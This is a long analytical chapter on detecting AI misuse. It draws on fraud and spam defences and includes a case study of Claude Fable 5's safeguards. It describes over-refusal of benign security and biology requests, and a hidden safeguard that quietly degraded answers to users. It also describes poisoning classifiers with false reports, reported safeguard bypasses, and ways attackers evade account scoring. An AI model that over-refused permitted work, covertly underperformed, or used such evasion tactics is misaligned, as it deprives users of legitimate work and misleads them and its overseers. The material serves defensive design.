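Stein and colleagues charted a phishing attack that Facebook detected in its eighth hour, when the attackers were already using stolen accounts to steal more. They argue that a classifier with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Facebook therefore let its engineers add features and load new models without restarting the system. Some of the classifiers' input counts updated within 15 milliseconds, while features that required searching the whole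 day's data could take a day.

A working attack prompt can spread as people copy it, although AI misuse doesn't spread directly from account to account. Suppose people use a new prompt ten times on the first day and the number of uses doubles daily. A fix at the end of the second day would come after 30 uses, and a fix at the end of the seventh day would come after 1,270.

An AI service that shares Facebook's preference for speed should keep its hasty fixes narrow, because it handles so much traffic. On 10 million exchanges a day, an emergency classifier with a 2% false positive rate would wrongly flag 200,000, about 40 times as many as the lenient setting in the running example. If the classifier ran only on the 1% of traffic that most resembled the attack, it would wrongly flag about 2,000.

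Google's experts could write rules by hand when a new kind of bad advertisement appeared. Sculley and colleagues could also train a model on a large dataset within minutes, using hundreds of machines to prepare the data and one to train the model. Their most effective methods used a separate model to tell each kind of bad advertisement from good ones. An AI company that did the same could add a detector for a new attack, and later remove it, without disturbing the rest of its system.

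They also saved a copy of all the data the system had on an advertisement when an expert labelled it, because the content could change afterwards. A misuse team needs to do the same when a model has read web pages or files during an exchange. Without a copy, the team may be unable to reproduce the attack if the attacker later edits the page.

To check whether a response was working, Facebook turned it off for a small group of users and compared the results. For example, it could see whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. An AI company could use this method for mild responses, such as switching to a weaker model on low-risk subjects. It can't give weapons instructions to a random group of users as a test, so for serious misuse it has to rely on reviewers and red teams.

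### False reports that poison the training data

Attackers can exploit a system that learns from new cases by supplying some of those cases themselves. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) warn that attackers will try to exploit a system's ability to adapt. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls just 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter useless. They also used a more targeted attack to make the filter block particular messages that a victim would otherwise have received.

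For an AI company, the danger of poisoned labels comes mainly from outside tips, user reports and appeals. Someone could report harmless accounts as dangerous, or appeal against a correct ban in the hope that a reviewer will relabel the evidence as harmless. Poisoning the training data with false reports is easier when positives are scarce. An attacker would have to supply about 10,000 examples to control 1% of a million harmless ones, but would need reviewers to accept only one false report to control about 1% of a set of 100 confirmed positives.

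Like some spam filters, Facebook gave more weight to reports from people who had been reliable, and it limited how many reports each person could make. Neither measure helps much with a stranger's first report, which may be the most valuable kind for serious misuse, so a person has to investigate it.

Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring how each new message affects the filter and refusing to train on those that do serious damage. A misuse team could apply this to batches of reports from the same source by training one copy of the classifier without the batch and one with it, then testing both on held-out exchanges it trusts. Suppose the first copy catches 180 of 200 attacks and wrongly flags 50 of 100,000 harmless exchanges. If adding a batch changes these figures to 181 and 54, chance could easily explain the difference. If it changes them to 180 and 400, someone should read the reports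 before the team uses them.

The held-out exchanges must come from a source that outsiders can't influence, because a check that learns what is normal from contaminated data can fail. The test also can't detect damage to the classifier's performance on subjects that the held-out set doesn't cover. It can reject a correctly labeled batch, since examples of a new attack may worsen results on the old ones. A reviewer should therefore check rejected batches before they are discarded. To catch damage that builds up over many small batches, the team can compare the current classifier with one from several months earlier.

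### Learning a new attack from a few examples

When a new attack appears, a team may have only one or two genuine examples. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues had a language model write many variations on such examples and trained defences on them. With one example of each attack strategy, their best method, a retrained classifier for the user's input, cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and that of less similar attacks more than 15-fold.

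A few examples can therefore help a lot, but the gap between the two results shows the risk of overfitting to one version of an attack. The variations share the original's incidental details, so if the original happens to mention a university, the classifier may learn to block requests that mention universities. The attacker can then avoid detection by leaving the university out. Stein and colleagues warn against overfitting to superficial features in this way.

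Before releasing a patch, the team should test it on new versions of the attack written by someone who hasn't seen the training examples. The team should also test it on harmless requests written in the same style as the attack, or it won't notice if the patch blocks the style instead of the harm. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* started from at least 30 examples of each threat. Having that many gives a team more variety to learn from, but waiting to collect them gives attackers more time.

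### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with visible and hidden safeguards. The visible classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Flagged requests visibly fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't comparable with the refusal rates given earlier. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges.

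Security researchers soon complained about the safeguards. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said in a post reported by SC Media that the model rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Biology users had the same trouble. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was answered by the weaker model.

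When users asked about building frontier AI models, the hidden safeguard made Fable 5's answers less useful without telling them. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours, mainly because users could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the model's best. On June 10 Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible and switch these requests to Opus 4.8, as it did for other subjects.

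Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, while a hidden one can cover a narrower range of requests and produce very few false positives. This reasoning is much like Facebook's, and it is sound as far as detection is concerned. But Facebook deceived suspected phishers about messages to other people, whereas Anthropic's safeguard could mislead paying customers about their own work. Hiding it also deprived Anthropic of information, because users can't report false positives they don't know about. After reversing the policy, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

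On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

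That figure concerns one known technique, and Anthropic doesn't report how well the classifier handles variations on it. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The case is also weak evidence of how fast a company can patch a live service, because the model was offline for the 18 days between the suspension and the announcement.

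Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. It also argues that its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose, worked as intended. A small bypass may let an attacker make requests in that band but not the seriously harmful ones beyond it. The margin gives the company time to respond, but it also blocks some users' harmless requests.

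Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. In early July, the company published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list includes debugging and secure coding among the uses they are not meant to stop, so the extra flags were false positives by the company's own definition.

Alongside that list, Anthropic published a draft scale for deciding which reported bypasses need the fastest response. The scale rates a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools stays at level 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic plans to act immediately on the most severe bypasses. It also opened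 a programme for researchers to report bypasses, which should help it spot new ones sooner.

False flags later fell on at least some subjects. The August retraining sharply reduced biology fallbacks. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, though it published no recall figure. When the company released new models in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That count includes correct interventions, so false positives may not have fallen by the same share. The delay had mattered to customers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

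## Judging accounts instead of single messages

Some requests look the same whether or not the person sending them is honest. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer repairing a product or from someone planning to break into one. The message alone isn't enough to tell these two people apart, but the rest of their accounts may differ a great deal. For the same reason, banks judge the card as well as the payment, and mail providers judge the sender as well as the message.

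### What an account's record adds

Before scoring a payment, a bank compares it with the card's history. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues list features such as average spending per week or month, the number of payments per day or in the same shop, and the location of the latest purchases. A €900 camera may be an ordinary purchase for one customer and a strange one for another who rarely spends more than €40. A thief can choose the amount but usually doesn't know the owner's habits and can't change the card's history. These features can take a lot of computing, so banks often calculate them in advance.

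An AI company could judge an account by its age, the share of its messages on sensitive subjects, and how often the user rewords a refused request. A question about a pathogen is less worrying from an account with a year of biology coursework in its history than from one that opened yesterday and has asked about nothing else.

Mail providers keep similar records on the addresses and servers that send mail. The simplest reputation score is the share of a sender's past mail that was spam, but a sender with one message would then score either 0% or 100%. A common correction pulls short records towards the average:

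estimated spam share = (spam received + *k* × average spam share) / (messages received + *k*)

Suppose 40% of all mail is spam and *k* is 10. A new sender whose only message was spam gets an estimated spam rate of 5/11, or 45%, while a sender with 990 spam messages out of 1,000 gets 98%. Spammers need time to build a good record or money to buy one, whereas they can reword a message in seconds.

Links between accounts are further evidence. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention research that drew useful features from the network connecting cardholders with shops. If several stolen cards had all been used in one small shop, for example, the bank might look harder at other cards used there. Tran (2022), in *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues*, proposed a method that spreads a few known labels through a network of payments. Methods of this kind look for scores that agree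 with the known labels and also keep down a penalty for differences between linked cases:

penalty = sum over all links of (strength of link × |difference between the two scores|^*p*)

Suppose an account shares a payment card with a banned account, a link of strength 3, and an office network with a trusted account, a link of strength 1. If the banned account scores 1, the trusted one scores 0 and *p* is 2, the penalty is lowest when the first account scores 0.75. That score is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it isn't a 75% probability of misuse.

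One confirmed case can lead to many more labels, which matters when positives are scarce. A bank that confirms a fraud checks the card's other recent payments. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigating a set of AI-generated social media posts led the company to a much larger operation around a supposed think tank, and that it banned a cluster of accounts.

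These labels apply to accounts, not to individual messages. A banned user may also have asked for cooking recipes, so labelling the user's whole history harmful would repeat the mistake of labelling every message in a red-team session harmful. Forty accounts run by one group provide much less variety than 40 unrelated attackers, and the group's accounts should all go on the same side of the split between training and test data.

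### Adding up the flags

Suppose a message classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. A flag is then 60 times as likely on a harmful message as on a harmless one, so each flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 60:

odds after *n* flags = prior odds × 60ⁿ

If an account with prior odds of 1 in 100,000 has sent only three messages and the classifier flags all three, the odds become 216,000 / 100,000, or 2.16 to 1, a probability of about 68%. Counting accounts gives the same result. Among ten million such accounts, about 100 would belong to attackers. If those attackers send only harmful messages, the classifier would flag all three messages from about 22 of them and from ten innocent users.

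Three mediocre flags can therefore be much stronger evidence than one, but the calculation assumes that the flags are independent, and flags on one user's messages seldom are. A toxicology student whose first question triggers a false alarm will probably ask another on the same subject. Suppose that after one flag, the classifier flags the next message 80% of the time for an attacker and 50% of the time for a harmless user. Each later flag then multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by only 1.6.

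| Messages sent, all flagged | Probability of misuse, independent flags | Probability of misuse, related flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.15% |

Under the invented costs used earlier, a ban was worthwhile when the probability of misuse was above 25%. The calculation that treats flags as independent would justify banning the account after three flags, while the other would barely justify refusing its requests. A team can reduce the problem by counting at most one flag per conversation or subject, and by measuring on past accounts how often a harmless user's first flag is followed by a second.

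Correlated errors also help attackers. If a classifier's errors are independent, it can catch only 5% of an attacker's messages and still have a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of 100. This is encouraging for preventing biological weapons attacks, because an attacker would probably need to ask questions for weeks or months. But a disguise that gets one message past the classifier may work for all 100.

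Heavy users cause a different error. Someone who sends 500 harmless messages will get about five flags by chance, and has an 88% chance of getting at least three. A rule that banned users after three flags would ban most of the service's busiest customers.

Dividing an account's flags by its messages helps, but serious misuse may be a small part of what an attacker does. Suppose an attacker sends 500 messages, 10 of them harmful. The classifier will flag about 11 on average, 6 of them correctly. Eleven flags in 500 messages raise the odds of this kind of misuse only about 18-fold, less than a single flag does for an account with one message.

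### Keeping a running score

A company that watches accounts over months also has to decide how to count unflagged messages. In the simple calculation, each one multiplies the odds of misuse by about 0.4, because 40% of harmful messages and 99% of harmless ones go unflagged. An attacker could exploit this by sending ten harmless messages first. Three flags would then bring the probability of misuse to only 0.025%, instead of the 68% they would give without those messages.

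Quality inspectors in factories use a running total that avoids this problem. Adapted to accounts, it starts at 1 and never falls below 1:

new score = the larger of 1 and (old score × factor for the latest message)

Sending ten harmless messages first no longer helps the attacker, and three flags in a row still raise the score to 216,000. A busy user's scattered flags rarely add up, because five unflagged messages cancel one flag. The score is no longer a probability, so the team has to test it on past accounts to choose a threshold.

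An attacker could keep this score low by following each harmful message with five harmless ones. The team could also run a slower check, such as comparing an account's flags over a month with those of other users who ask about the same subject.

### Suspensions and investigations

OpenAI already ties some responses to repeated flags. Its *Cybersecurity checks* page says it may suspend a customer's access to its specialist cyber models when suspicious activity in the customer's traffic passes set thresholds. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, described a milder response in OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. It sent a flagged request to a weaker model, and after repeated flags it could send all of the user's requests there until the user resolved the flags through identity checks or the restriction lapsed.

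Investigators deal with groups of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that the company disrupted in October 2026. In August, OpenAI had banned accounts used by a scam operation in Cambodia and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI says that when it disables an account, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

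Links between accounts can implicate innocent people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators of the Russian campaign recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. If those researchers had ChatGPT accounts, a graph method could have linked them to the operators through shared documents or contacts. Links are therefore better used to choose which accounts to investigate than to ban accounts automatically.

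Summaries can help investigators see what several conversations have in common. A system like the one used to explain the nuclear classifier's false alarms could also help them spot a user who asks for the parts of an attack in separate conversations, each harmless by itself.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that an attacker's apparent sophistication no longer reliably shows how dangerous they are, because AI supplies skills they lack. An account score based on expert vocabulary could therefore miss a capable attacker with little expertise and flag a legitimate professional.

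### Verified access for security professionals

A company can also ask users who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic relax their cyber safeguards for people who pass identity checks and describe their work. OpenAI launched its programme as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
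|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
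| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests and vulnerability research |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also supply evidence such as a recognised accreditation, and attest that it runs background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

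Verification should lower both the prior odds of misuse and the weight given to each flag. Suppose the checks reduce the prior odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Three independent flags would give a probability of misuse of about 2% instead of 68%. But a professional tester's legitimate requests look like attacks, so the false positive rate for testers might be 30% instead of 1%. Each flag would then only double the odds, and after three flags the probability of misuse would still be below one in a million.

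Message flags are therefore weak evidence against a verified tester, so the company has to find out whether the work is authorised. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI advises customers whose AI agents can take sensitive actions to check each action against the approved scope before it runs.

Verified users still face some restrictions. At every tier, Anthropic bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. When OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to approved defenders, its safeguards still blocked credential theft and malware deployment. Some legitimate work also stays blocked. Daybreak Blue users get standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still interrupt work that a tier allows.

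A verified account is also more valuable to steal. Anthropic requires members to replace their API keys, the codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. It will tighten the rules for Defense Access on December 15, 2026. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key.

### Privacy, wrongful bans and appeals

To judge accounts, a company has to keep records about people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Anthropic requires data retention for its cyber programme, though some organisations are exempt. It plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the programme also requires human review of automated flags by default.

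Under OpenAI's rules, customers whose data it doesn't retain face blocks on individual requests as well as the usual account limits. These customers get more privacy but probably more interruptions. A company could also store less by keeping only the number and subject of each account's flags. That would be less intrusive than keeping conversations, but reviewers could not check whether the flags were right.

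A mistake about an account does much more harm than a mistake about a message, because it affects everything the user does. Even at the 68% probability of misuse in the favourable calculation above, about a third of the banned users would be innocent. A person should read the conversations before a ban, and if possible a different person should hear the appeal, because the first reviewer may repeat their own error.

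Identity checks can fail too. OpenAI says it removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue members because of a technical error in its verification process. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

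These refusals make poor labels for misuse. Anthropic may turn an organisation down because it can't confirm the organisation's identity, because local law could compel the organisation to hand over access, or because the organisation mainly serves military or intelligence customers. None of these reasons shows that anyone tried to do harm. Successful appeals are more useful when the ban came from a misuse classifier, because they identify harmless accounts that looked suspicious.

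### New accounts, shared accounts and resellers

A new account has no record. If the company trusts it, a banned user can return by opening another one, but every new customer suffers if the company treats new accounts as suspicious. A sensible compromise is to start with the average prior probability of misuse and limit the riskiest requests until the user has built a record or passed an identity check. Companies can also look for links to banned accounts, though a shared network address may only mean that two people belong to the same household or university.

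Business accounts raise the opposite problem, because one account can cover thousands of people. Suppose an app sends 50,000 harmless messages a day from 10,000 users. The classifier will flag about 500 of them, give or take 22 by chance, so three extra flags from one attacker won't stand out. OpenAI therefore asks businesses to attach a separate identifier to each user's requests, which lets it suspend one person after human review and warnings. If a business doesn't provide identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, and customers who want access back before the seven-day period ends must contact support.

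This system depends on the business being honest. A reseller who serves attackers could give the same person a new identifier every day, or spread their requests over many accounts. OpenAI bans members from reselling Daybreak access or passing it on to their customers. Its separate partner programme lets approved security firms use the models on a customer's behalf, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says access stays with the firm. Anthropic has a similar rule for managed services, in which a firm's own staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed.

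Such rules don't stop illegal resale. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. Its officials said that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). When an attacker uses a reseller, the AI company may ban the reseller's account and never learn who the attacker was.

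### Attackers who leave for open models

Open models are a more basic limit on judging accounts, because anyone can run them without an account at an AI company. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference that the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek are easy to overcome, and that an attacker can start a new session and try again. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given very basic instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

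A ban prevents only the harm that the attacker couldn't do with the next best tool. The 25% threshold for a ban came from assuming that banning an innocent user does 500 units of harm and banning an attacker prevents 1,500. If the attacker could still do two-thirds of that harm with an open model, the ban prevents only 500 units and the threshold rises to 50%. A company should therefore require stronger evidence to ban someone for simple hacking, where open models are good substitutes, than for work that only its best model can do.

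The British officials say the attacks they have seen exploit known weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The attacks also generate a lot of noise that defenders can track. Once an attacker moves to an open model, the target may be the only organisation able to detect the misuse.
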